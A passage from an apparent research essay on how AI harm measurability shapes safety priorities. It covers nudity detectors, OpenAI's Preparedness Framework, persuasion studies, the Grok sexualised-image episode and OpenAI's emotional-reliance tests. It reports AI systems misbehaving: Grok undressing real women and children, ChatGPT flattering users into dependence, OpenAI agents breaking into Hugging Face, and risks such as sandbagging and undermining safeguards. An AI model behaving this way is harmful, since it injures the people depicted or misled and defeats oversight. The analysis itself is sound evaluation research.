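| FLUX (8 steps) | 64.6% to 26.6% | 82.4% to 42.8% |
| MeanFlow (4 steps) | 70.9% to 15.2% | 80.8% to 49.6% |

On both generators, the method removed a larger share of the nudity than of the violence. Choi and Yoon tuned its settings on nudity and reused them for violence, which may have widened the difference. The lack of a detector made violence more work to study, which is fairly direct evidence for the measurability claim. But the obstacle was modest, since a small program trained on an existing dataset was enough to overcome it. Choi and Yoon did not test the method on self-harm or hate symbols and do not claim that it works for them.

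They also guarded against Goodhart's law. A method that uses NudeNet to steer a generator might learn to avoid detection by NudeNet without removing the nudity, so in their main experiments they steered with one detector and scored with another. In a further test, they steered with NudeNet and had two vision-language models, LLaVA and GPT-4o, judge the results. Steering with either detector worked about equally well.

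### The case for keeping the standard test

The standard test remains in use partly because it lets newcomers compare a method with years of earlier work. Kumar and colleagues could compare their results with 16 others, which would have been difficult if every team had invented its own measure. Their table also makes large differences easy to see, such as 646 detections versus 15.

Nudity detectors also save human time. In the Adversarial Nibbler project, a rater spent just over five minutes on each picture and its prompt. Five raters checked each of the 1,518 pairs, which took more than 630 hours in total. At the same pace, rating the 4,703 I2P pictures would take about 1,960 hours for each method tested. A simple question about nudity would take less time than the detailed form those raters completed, but NudeNet needs no human time. As in the earlier example of the doctoral student, automatic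 scoring also makes it practical to collect enough pictures for a reliable result.

An automatic test also spares people from looking at thousands of disturbing images. Quaye and colleagues blurred pictures by default and hired professional raters who had access to support. They thought it unethical to make participants check one another's submissions. A researcher who demanded human ratings for every new method would have to keep finding people willing to do this work.

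These last two arguments support automatic scoring in general, including scoring by a vision-language judge. Only comparability favours NudeNet in particular, but two teams can get 646 and 1,234 detections from the same generator, which weakens that argument. The count is most useful when a team runs every method itself under the same settings, as Chen and colleagues did with the main competing methods.

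Researchers could keep the test and improve it by stating the threshold, reporting detections of feet, bellies and armpits separately, and counting the pictures that no longer show what the prompt asked for. Kil and colleagues use their new judge for the main results and put the NudeNet and Q16 scores in an appendix for anyone who needs the old comparison.

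## What developers, standards bodies and lawmakers wrote down

Researchers who test image generators for nudity rarely explain why they chose it over other harms. Companies, standards bodies and legislatures publish their reasons more often, and OpenAI explicitly requires a harm to be measurable before giving it the closest attention. Published reasons can leave out the real ones, so they are better evidence when the institution's later actions match them.

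### OpenAI's five conditions

*Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (OpenAI, 2023) listed four catastrophic risks that the company would track in its models: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and autonomous action by the model. OpenAI presented them as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It did not require a risk to be measurable, and it called its thresholds speculative.

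The company rewrote these rules in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a *Tracked Category* as a dangerous capability that the company measures at each covered release and prepares safeguards for. A capability must create a risk that meets five conditions:

1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
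3. Severe: in a plausible scenario, thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or the economy loses hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

Three capabilities met all five criteria: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes them as areas with "mature evaluations".

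Under OpenAI's written criteria, a risk can be plausible, new and deadly and still miss the main list because nobody can test for it. That is close to the measurability claim in a company's own words. The condition requires only that OpenAI be able to construct a test, so it is looser than it first appears. But the test has to track the harm, which makes the condition stricter than ease of scoring. A nudity count that includes armpits would probably not meet this requirement.

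OpenAI put five other capabilities on a second list, called Research Categories: long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. It said that some of these need more work "before they can be rigorously measured", while others cause no direct harm but could weaken existing safeguards.

Nuclear and radiological threats were on the tracked list in 2023, and OpenAI gave two reasons for moving them. Much of the knowledge needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, so the company cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting. A bomb maker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. The first reason is about whether the risk can be measured, and the second is about how plausible it is. OpenAI did not explain how much weight it gave to each.

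It also split up the old category of autonomous action. OpenAI put self-improvement, which has its own tests, on the tracked list, but judged that the threat models for replication and long-range autonomy were not yet mature. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a new benchmark, RepliBench, had just shown models coming close to autonomous replication. If he was right, a test for replication existed and the capability still did not qualify, which suggests that OpenAI required more than a benchmark result.

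OpenAI promised to develop better tests for every risk on the research list, so low measurability became a reason to improve measurement. But only tracked capabilities have thresholds that automatically require action. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, kept its largest planned run on hold, and expanded monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A score helped redirect a budget, as the measurability claim predicts. However, OpenAI's agents had also just broken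 into the AI platform Hugging Face, and that incident might have led to much of the same spending without any score.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model Critical and still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In 2023 OpenAI graded persuasion by comparing a model with human persuaders. A "low" model could persuade about as well as a poor article, and a "medium" one about as well as an ordinary opinion piece or a conversation with a typical stranger. A "high" model would match someone able to change opinion across a country. A "critical" one could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest. The company worried that a model could supply strong persuasion for almost nothing, when it normally takes a lot of human effort.

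OpenAI had committed to releasing only models that scored medium or below on these grades once safeguards were in place. In its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, it rated the model's written persuasion just inside the medium range.

Persuasion is on neither list in the 2025 framework. OpenAI wrote that the framework covers risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it did not say which criterion they failed. It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and that it would address persuasion through its usage rules, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

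Going through the conditions one at a time narrows the possibilities:

| Condition | Why persuasion might meet it | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | OpenAI itself wrote in 2023 that a "high" model could dramatically affect elections | The path from a changed vote to mass death or economic ruin is long |
| Measurable | Researchers can compare people's opinions or donations with and without a conversation | Effects in a trial may not track effects in an election |
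| Severe | OpenAI called a "critical" model a weapon for controlling nation-states | A stolen election need not kill thousands or cost hundreds of billions |
| Net new | A model could hold millions of personal conversations at almost no cost | Parties and advertisers persuaded millions of people before AI |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People who have changed their minds may resist correction | Opponents and journalists have time to reply |

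The only technical ground Mowshowitz found for the exclusion was the last condition, and he thought it a weak one. If a model is persuasive enough, it may prevent people from undoing the damage by persuading them not to try. Severity is at least as likely a ground, since OpenAI's explanation refers directly to its definition of severe harm. Little, if anything, in that explanation concerns measurability.

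Measurability did come up as an explanation in the reactions to the change, but from someone with no stated part in the decision. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) spoke to an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named and thought the change reasonable. This researcher considered persuasion difficult to evaluate before release and more amorphous than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. The article also quoted several critics, including Oren Etzioni, who formerly ran the Allen Institute for AI and wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues".

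### How well persuasion can be measured

Researchers had measured persuasion by chatbots before OpenAI dropped it. Goldman and Kahn mention work at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. Later, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, which are easy to count.

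*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) shows why counting may not be enough. In an experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 after a single, openly persuasive conversation.

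A company that wanted a quick test would choose the single conversation and get a figure 21 times larger than the slow test's. Which test better reflects the danger depends on how a propagandist would use the model, and a campaign might use it both ways. Persuasion is therefore measurable in the sense that experimenters can get a clear number, but it is uncertain whether that number satisfies OpenAI's second condition.

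The expense of human experiments may also have contributed to OpenAI's decision to give up on persuasion, but it cannot fully explain it. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that frequent releases called for "scalable" evaluations, meaning automated tests, and it runs these on every covered model before release. An experiment with thousands of people over eight weeks would fit badly into that schedule. But OpenAI's framework also provides for slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies in biology, so the company will consider paying for some slower tests. It more likely gave up on persuasion because it thought the harm was less severe or easier to repair.

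### Manipulation on other lists

Google DeepMind made the opposite decision in September 2025, when the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The two companies made their decisions within six months of each other and had access to the same published research on persuasion, so the state of measurement can't have determined what they decided.

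Goldman and Kahn reported in April 2025 that some members of the European Parliament were worried that a draft of the EU's Code of Practice made testing for threats to democracy voluntary. The final Code, published that July, kept harmful manipulation among the four main risks that developers who sign it must assess.

OpenAI had to address manipulation again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet the European Code and a Californian law. The document covers all four of the Code's risks. It sets out tiers of danger, with descriptions and examples, for three of them, but has only a short paragraph on manipulation, with no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

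Immaturity alone does not explain the missing tiers for manipulation. OpenAI wrote three tiers for loss of control, even though it describes most of them as exploratory. One could adapt the four levels of 2023 into similar tiers for manipulation. OpenAI (2026) also said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for how it handles the most serious risks, and that framework still omits persuasion.

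The difference between the two documents is good evidence of the law's influence. Persuasion went back on a list after a code came into force, though the code did not make it much easier to measure. The law also used a lower bar for severity, since the governance framework covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in losses. But the law did not produce a test. Measurability seems to matter more later, when a company decides how much to do about a risk it has been told to include.

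### How MLCommons chose its categories

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, was best known for benchmarks of computing speed when it set up a safety group at the end of 2023. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) presented a trial version with more than 43,000 tests for chatbots. The group had defined 13 hazard categories and wrote tests for seven: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, hate, and suicide and self-harm. It did not write tests for the other six: defamation, elections, intellectual property, privacy, specialised advice and sexual content.

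Difficulty of measurement could explain most of those six, but severity explains the choice better, because the first seven categories are mainly crimes and threats to life. A rater cannot tell whether a statement is defamatory without knowing whether it is false, or whether an address is private without knowing whether it is already public. Sexual content is an exception, because a rater can recognise it by reading.

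MLCommons added tests for sexual content in version 1.0, which *AILuminate* (2025) describes. It treats sexual content as a "contextual" hazard because some developers want their systems to produce it, and anyone using the standard can leave it out. Sharing intimate images without consent falls under a separate category, sex-related crimes, which is part of the minimum for every system.

MLCommons could separate nudity from consent because it was testing text. A chatbot fails the test if it helps with or encourages non-consensual sharing, and a written request can make the lack of consent clear, for instance by asking how to post an ex-partner's private photographs anonymously. Consent is therefore reasonably measurable for chatbots, even though image detectors can't assess it because the information is missing from the picture.

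The working group chose hazards by consensus. Anyone could join, though most participants were researchers and engineers. The group wanted a list that was simple, clearly defined and easy to apply, so that companies and governments would adopt it and human annotators would all follow the same rules. Such requirements favour harms people can agree on. Version 1.0 still listed bias, which people judge very differently, as future work. *AILuminate* also states that the list classifies hazardous content and was not developed to assess the risk of actual harm.

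Convenience most clearly influenced the form of the tests. The group began with language models as a "tractable starting point", partly because benchmarks already existed for them. It limited each test to one prompt and one response, which allowed precise assessment but left out dangers that build up over a long conversation. In the trial version, it also skipped false refusals, where a chatbot declines a harmless request. The group had suitable prompts but lacked the resources to judge the answers.

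MLCommons based its choice of categories largely on severity and consensus. Because its benchmark tests only single exchanges, however, the results could miss slow manipulation even if manipulation had its own category.

### People who measure stereotyping

Company employees who study bias face these problems daily. *Representational harms* occur when a system demeans a social group, stereotypes it or fails to acknowledge that it exists. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 people whose jobs included measuring such harms in systems built on language models. Six worked for big technology companies, three for AI start-ups, two for large companies in other industries and one for a non-profit.

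The hour-long interviews took place between June and August 2024. The researchers asked each person to describe a real attempt at measurement, then went through seven qualities a test might have, such as validity, reliability and scalability. They stopped interviewing once they had heard no new problems in several interviews in a row.

All 12 had run into problems that kept them from using public tests, and five could not use any. They usually complained that a test did not measure what it was supposed to. One person examined a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in hate speech detectors and found that many samples merely contained words about gender. Half were uneasy about any public benchmark because the answers may have been in a model's training data.

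Others could not tell what a score meant. One described getting a number and then having to decide "when will this number become problematic?" Tests also missed local context. For example, a general list of racial stereotypes had little to do with how people used a particular product at work.

One remark directly supports the measurability claim. A participant said that these difficulties did not arise for things anyone can observe, such as whether a system produces phone numbers. Exposed skin is observable in much the same way. But when choosing tests, participants cared first about validity and fit. They rarely considered reliability and seldom rejected a test because it was slow or expensive. Many built their own tests from company data rather than give up on testing for the harm.

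When they did give something up, it was often because of obstacles that an accurate test would not remove by itself. Several put off measuring a harm when they saw no clear way to fix it. As one explained, "You only have so many hours in a week." Four said they had little incentive to measure representational harms, especially compared with harms such as poorer service for some users.

The sample was small and probably skewed. Harvey and colleagues sent 73 cold emails and got one interview from them, and many people declined because of confidentiality agreements. The researchers believe people who had struggled with public tests were more likely to take part. Everyone interviewed already had the job of measuring these harms, so the study could not include companies that had found the task too hard and never assigned it.

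### Meta borrows a film rating

A company can also borrow a standard that the public already trusts instead of defining harm itself. In October 2025 Meta announced that Instagram would put users under 18 into a setting guided by the PG-13 film rating, and that they would need a parent's permission to leave it. The setting hid or stopped recommending posts with strong language, certain risky stunts and marijuana paraphernalia. Meta applied the same guide to its AI chatbots, which were meant to avoid giving teenagers answers that would feel out of place in a PG-13 film.

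Meta said it wanted an independent standard familiar to parents. Two months earlier, Reuters had reported that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Theodore Porter's account of distrusted institutions fits this sequence well, because Meta also needed an outside rule to protect it after its own judgement had come under attack.

The Motion Picture Association, whose ratings come from panels of parents, objected that Meta appeared to rely heavily on automated classification. It feared that the public would blame film ratings for Meta's mistakes.

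The objection shows what changes when software applies a rule that people used to apply. Some of PG-13 is easy to automate, such as the limit on strong swear words, but film raters can waive even that when the context justifies it. No panel of parents could vote on every Instagram post. Chatbots are even harder to rate because they write something new in every conversation, whereas a film is finished before anyone rates it.

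A film rating is also of little use for judging harms that arise from a relationship. A chatbot could encourage a lonely 14-year-old to depend on it for months and never swear, mention drugs or describe sex, so the whole conversation could be acceptable in a PG-13 film.

### The European ban on nudification apps

European lawmakers chose a rule based on consent. The European Commission (December 2026), in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, announced that a ban on AI tools for undressing people in pictures began to apply on 2 December 2026. The ban covers intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people made without their consent. It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

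Lawmakers adopted the main rule even though a pixel-based nudity detector cannot distinguish a posed nude from an identical fabricated one, and so cannot apply it. If institutions regulated only what they could easily detect, they would have banned AI-generated nudity in general or done nothing.

However, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amendment that added the ban also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission had proposed tying that delay to the technical standards companies would need to comply, which were late. The amendment thus delayed rules that depended on agreed methods of assessment, but not the ban, which was prompted by public anger over fake nude images.

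Enforcement may lead regulators to use nudity detectors again. A regulator can identify the most blatant apps from their advertising, without examining any pictures. A general image editor is harder to judge because it has many innocent uses. The obvious test is to upload photographs of clothed volunteers who have not agreed to be undressed, ask the editor to undress them, and count how often it does. Because the testers already know that consent is missing, a nudity detector is enough to score the results.

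That test would measure something close to the offence, so it would be better than counting nudity in images that don't depict an identifiable person. It would not show whether an image editor can distinguish a person who consents from one who does not. The easiest way to pass is to refuse to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph, including an adult who wants a nude picture of herself. Many people would consider that a minor loss, given how much abuse these tools enable. But consent would then have no effect on what the software does, even though the law is based on it.

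The ban on nudification also leaves out other fabricated images made without consent. It does not cover a picture of the same woman fully clothed at a party she never attended, because that picture is neither intimate nor sexually explicit.

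## Whether priorities match harm in use

The European ban on nudification apps followed public anger over images that people had already made. Researchers' priorities can also be checked against events, by comparing what they test with what people ask AI systems to do and the injuries that follow.

### What people ask a chatbot for

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to OpenAI's chatbots from April 2023 to May 2024 to anyone who let them publish the conversations. They collected about a million conversations and ran them through OpenAI's moderation tool. Yu and colleagues cite the resulting prevalence figures, from 5.93% for sexual content to 0.05% for self-harm, but leave out the 0.70% for harassment.

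Sexual content was by far the most common of these harms, so its prominence in safety tests might simply reflect demand. The eight image datasets that Bavalatti and colleagues pooled allow a rough check:

| Harm | Share flagged in WildChat | Prompts in the image datasets | Prompts per percentage point of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 56,227 | about 9,500 |
| Violence | 0.79% | 3,790 | about 4,800 |
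| Hate | 0.14% | 8,660 | about 62,000 |

Hate has more than twice as many prompts as violence. If the number of prompts followed demand, violence would have more than five times as many as hate. Ease of detection does not explain the difference either, because the detectors in the 2023 Adversarial Nibbler project caught 59% of violent pictures and only 30% of hateful ones. Researchers probably tested for hate because they thought it important.

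The figure for sexual content depends heavily on SafeGenExplicit56k, the collection of captions from explicit pictures. Without it, about 2,600 to 8,200 sexual prompts remain, or roughly 440 to 1,400 per percentage point of use. Sexual content would then have the fewest prompts of the three relative to demand.

WildChat records text conversations, so if researchers followed demand, sexual content should dominate tests of language models. Those tests instead concentrate on subjects such as bias, hate and self-harm. Sexual content does dominate tests of image generators, for which there are nudity detectors that are easy to run. This pattern fits the measurability claim better than the demand explanation, although people may ask image generators for sexual content even more often than they ask chatbots.

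The prevalence figures come from a detector. The categories that Zhao and colleagues report do not include manipulation, so its prevalence is unknown. They also ran a second detector, Detoxify, which flagged 8.12% of users' messages. OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05%, and only 3.73% were flagged by both. When the researchers read messages that only one tool had flagged, they found that most were toxic, so each tool had missed many toxic messages. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), which describes another large collection of conversations, gives examples that OpenAI's tool missed, including a request for a story involving rape.

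A harm that is easy to detect will look more common than an equally common harm that detectors often miss. This makes it hard to fully separate prevalence from measurability when explaining which harms researchers prioritize.

### An error in the exposure estimates

Yu and colleagues used the WildChat figures to estimate how often a user would meet each kind of harmful response. Their formula is:

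calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The refusal rate is the share of a benchmark's harmful requests that a model turns down. Yu and colleagues illustrate the formula with Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024. As of August 2026, two of the four results in their main table did not follow from it:

| | Sexual content | Violence and extremism |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.0593 | 0.0079 |
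| Refusal rate in the main table | 0.848 | 0.806 |
| Result printed in the main table | 0.0012 | 0.0115 |
| Result recalculated from the main table | 0.0090 | 0.0015 |
| Refusal rate in the appendix | 0.806 | 0.848 |
| Result printed in the appendix | 0.0115 | 0.0012 |

The formula gives (1 − 0.848) × 0.0593 = 0.0090 for sexual content and (1 − 0.806) × 0.0079 = 0.0015 for violence. The appendix has the two refusal rates the other way round, and its results do follow from the formula. Yu and colleagues most likely swapped the refusal rates and the results between the two rows of the main table, but not the prevalences. The results for hate and self-harm are correct.

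The mistake reverses the conclusion about which type of content users met more often. The main table implies that they met violent content about ten times as often as sexual content, and the accompanying text repeats the wrong figure for violence. In the appendix, however, estimated exposure to sexual content is five to 14 times as high as exposure to violence for all 20 models listed.

Even the corrected figures are rough. The formula assumes that a model refuses real users as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts, which people wrote to test it. It also counts every flagged request that the model answers as an exposure to harm, including an erotic story that an adult wanted.

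### Whose conversations these were

Zhao and colleagues warn that their users were unusual. The chatbot was hosted on Hugging Face, a site popular with programmers, and people shared links to the chatbot on Reddit. Users didn't need an account, which may have attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid on a site where they could be identified.

Some of these users were also persistent. One prompt for getting around the chatbot's restrictions, called "Narotica", told it to write explicit sexual stories. Only 211 users sent it, a total of 3,903 times, or more than 18 times each on average. Counting messages gives such users far more weight than counting people would.

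The same moderation tool gives different results on other collections. In Open Assistant, whose conversations came from volunteers, the tool flagged 0.46% for harassment and 0.02% for sexual content. In ShareGPT, whose conversations users chose to share, sexual content was the most flagged category at 0.08%, followed by harassment and violence at 0.06% each.

*ShareChat* (2025) compares conversations from five chatbots and finds that average toxicity, as scored by Detoxify, was more than four times as high in conversations with Claude as in those with Perplexity. A company that based its tests on another company's users could easily choose the wrong priorities.

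### Frequency and severity

If the appendix figures were exactly right, Claude 3 Haiku would produce sexual content about 1,000 times as often as it gave a harmful response about self-harm (0.0115 compared with 0.000011). Sexual content would still be the smaller problem if a harmful response about self-harm did more than 1,000 times as much damage on average. That is quite possible, since the sexual content may be a story that somebody enjoyed, while the response about self-harm may contribute to a death.

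Yu and colleagues make a similar point about extremism, where twice as many failures may cause far more than twice the harm. They also built a trial benchmark that accounts for severity, using mental-health scenarios involving American teenagers. Experts helped set severity weights from 0 to 1, which the researchers combined with the quality of each model's responses and estimates of how many teenagers used the model.

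In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both fell short in 12.5% of responses, so an ordinary pass rate would have shown no difference between them. The estimated burden of potential harm was still about 14 times as high for OpenAI's model, mainly because Yu and colleagues estimated its share of users at 59%, compared with 3% for Claude.

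This kind of calculation requires usage data, which companies rarely publish, and expert judgement about severity. Pass rates can be calculated without either, which may be one reason so few benchmarks grade severity.

### Sexual deepfakes and the Grok episode

In sexual deepfakes, visible nudity often accompanies a grave harm. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for them, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, attribute these figures to researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Diego.

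In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, after X's owner, Elon Musk, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with about 312,000 in the previous nine.

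Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers the start of the surge, while the New York Times, where Conger and colleagues work, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, covered its peak:

| Source | Images examined | Dates | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | about 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire, 81% of them women |
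| New York Times | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | About 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children, or 3 million in 11 days |

The results agree fairly well. AI Forensics' percentages imply that about 43% of the images showed women in minimal attire, close to the newspaper's 41%.

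CCDH's estimate that Grok made more than 23,000 sexualised images of children is less certain because it is based on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone could put the true figure between about 19,000 and 28,000. AI Forensics found that 2% of the images it analysed showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but it used an AI model to estimate age and did not limit the count to sexualised images.

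All these figures count images. One woman may appear in hundreds of them, so nobody can work out from the totals how many people Grok's users targeted.

The estimates also do not measure consent. CCDH counted an image as sexual if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothes such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual, so Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would count. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH cautioned that it had not examined the prompts or original photographs, or determined whether the people shown had consented.

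Many of the images were plainly abusive. One woman replied to a picture of herself, "I didn't give you my permission". Indicator reported that Grok put a bikini on the corpse of Renée Good, whom an immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis, and accepted a request to add a swastika bikini to a photograph of a Holocaust survivor. These pictures are cruel because of who the women are and what happened to them, but a program that measured exposed skin would score them much like holiday snapshots.

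X first restricted the feature to paying users, then said it would stop Grok's public account from making "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. As Goodhart's law would predict, blocking one visible sign of the abuse shifted some of it to similar clothing. The restrictions did not cover Grok's app or website.

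The episode supports giving sexual imagery a great deal of attention, but it offers less support for the tests researchers most often use. The standard nudity test has an image generator draw people from written prompts. Grok's users instead uploaded or replied to photographs of real people, and many asked for swimwear rather than nudity. A generator could therefore do well on the standard test and still produce the kinds of images Grok did.

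Poor detection also cannot explain why X was slow to act. The New York Times sorted half a million images with two AI models and checked a selection by hand, and X could have done the same. During the surge, X's head of product announced that the site had just had its highest engagement ever, but did not mention the images. X restricted the feature only after victims and governments protested. Commercial interest and public pressure therefore explain its behaviour better than measurability does.

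### What incident records and surveys can add

Databases of AI incidents can mislead as a guide to priorities, even though they record harm and chatbot logs record only requests. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) describes about three million images as non-consensual, but CCDH had counted sexualised images based on clothing and poses, without determining consent. A researcher who relied on the OECD summary, which an AI system wrote, would wrongly think that somebody had measured consent.

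The record also counts the whole episode as one incident. A single wrongful arrest could count as one too, so a database with ten entries on each subject would not show that the two had done equal damage.

Incident records probably overrepresent visible harms as well. A fabricated picture can spread widely within hours, and a journalist can verify that it exists. Someone who gradually withdraws from friends to talk to a chatbot may never appear in the news unless they die or sue. If researchers chose their tests by counting incidents, they could reproduce the bias they were trying to correct.

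Incidents can still be a useful source of test questions. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) used a database of AI incidents and controversies to write new harmful requests. They then compared 24 models' rankings on these requests with the same models' rankings on nine existing safety tests combined. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.016 on a scale from −1 to 1. They agreed on which of two models was safer only about half the time, which is no better than chance.

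Seven of the nine tests checked whether models refused harmful requests, and two checked for harmful language in their output. When Deniz and colleagues used only the seven refusal tests, the correlation rose to 0.670, which means agreement on about five in six pairs of models. Most of the original disagreement came from averaging two different kinds of test into one score, so it doesn't show that existing tests cover the wrong harms.

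Surveys could reveal concern about harms that never become news, but only if they ask about those harms. The 2018 survey of American parents found more concern about graphic sex than about graphic violence, which matches the emphasis of image safety tests. But it asked about films, so it cannot show whether parents would worry more about manipulation or about a child's dependence on a chatbot. A better study would ask the public and specialists to rank the same list of harms, including some without a benchmark, and compare their rankings with the number of tests for each harm.

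### How OpenAI came to test for emotional reliance

OpenAI sold its chatbot for years before it began routinely testing for users' dependence on it. The company calls this problem *emotional reliance*, and its signs include an exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

OpenAI knew early about the risk of emotional reliance. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that a new voice feature in May 2024 prompted the company's first study of how ChatGPT affected users. That August, the safety report for GPT-4o included a section on emotional reliance. *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o's emotional impact* quotes the report's observation that early testers used language that "might indicate forming connections with the model". But emotional reliance was not one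 of the four risks whose ratings determined whether OpenAI could release a model.

In March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The share of users who returned each day or week was then a key measure of success, according to The Decoder. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought a planned update went too far in flattering users and keeping them talking. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes the New York Times as reporting that the team lost the argument when trials showed that users kept coming back.

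This is close to what the multitask model predicts. OpenAI had a precise number for how often people returned but only its staff's impressions of whether the chatbot was good for them, and it went with the number. The company's financial interest in people returning could explain the decision equally well. The New York Times also reported that OpenAI had not fully tested ChatGPT for flattery and did not see how many disturbing conversations were happening. Without a measure of the harm, the company could more easily underestimate it.

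Public pressure grew over the summer of 2025. PolitiFact reported that the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August, blaming ChatGPT for his death. On 19 October, Fortune (2025) described another user, Brooks, with whom the chatbot had agreed too readily.

Eight days later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that the company would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide, such as psychosis and mania, to its standard safety tests for future models. More than 170 clinicians had helped with the work.

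### What the new test measured

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test built from difficult conversations in which the company's existing models had responded badly. A language model judged whether each new response broke OpenAI's rules on unhealthy attachment. The August version of GPT-5 passed 50.7% of the time and the October version 97.6%.

OpenAI also estimated the improvement in two other ways, with much less dramatic results:

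| Method | Compared with | Fall in undesired responses |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test | August version of GPT-5 | 95% |
| Estimate from real conversations | August version of GPT-5 | about 80% |
| Clinicians' ratings of 507 responses | GPT-4o | 42% |

The clinicians found the smallest fall, even though they compared the new model with GPT-4o. One would expect that comparison to show the largest fall, because OpenAI had said that GPT-5 was already better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy reliance. The clinicians may have rated a different mix of conversations, or the automated judge may have applied a looser standard.

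The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of responses across mental health, suicide and emotional reliance. If half the responses were acceptable, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time. Emotional reliance is therefore measurable to some extent, but much less so than the presence of nudity.

Heightened attachment to ChatGPT is rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed possible signs of it in a given week, as did 0.03% of messages. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* pointed out that such small percentages represent many people. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% would be 1.2 million.

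Because these messages are rare, most alarms would be false, as with rare nudes on a large website. Even a detector that caught 98% of these messages and correctly passed 99% of the rest would raise about 34 false alarms for every real case it caught. OpenAI warned that small changes in its methods could greatly alter its estimates.

### Later results

The scores have stayed high since October 2025, though OpenAI has changed the test along the way:

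| Date of report | Previous model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 (August): 0.507 | GPT-5 (October): 0.976 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 (October): 0.986 | GPT-5.1 Instant: 0.945 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant: 0.995 | GPT-5.5 Instant: 0.963 |

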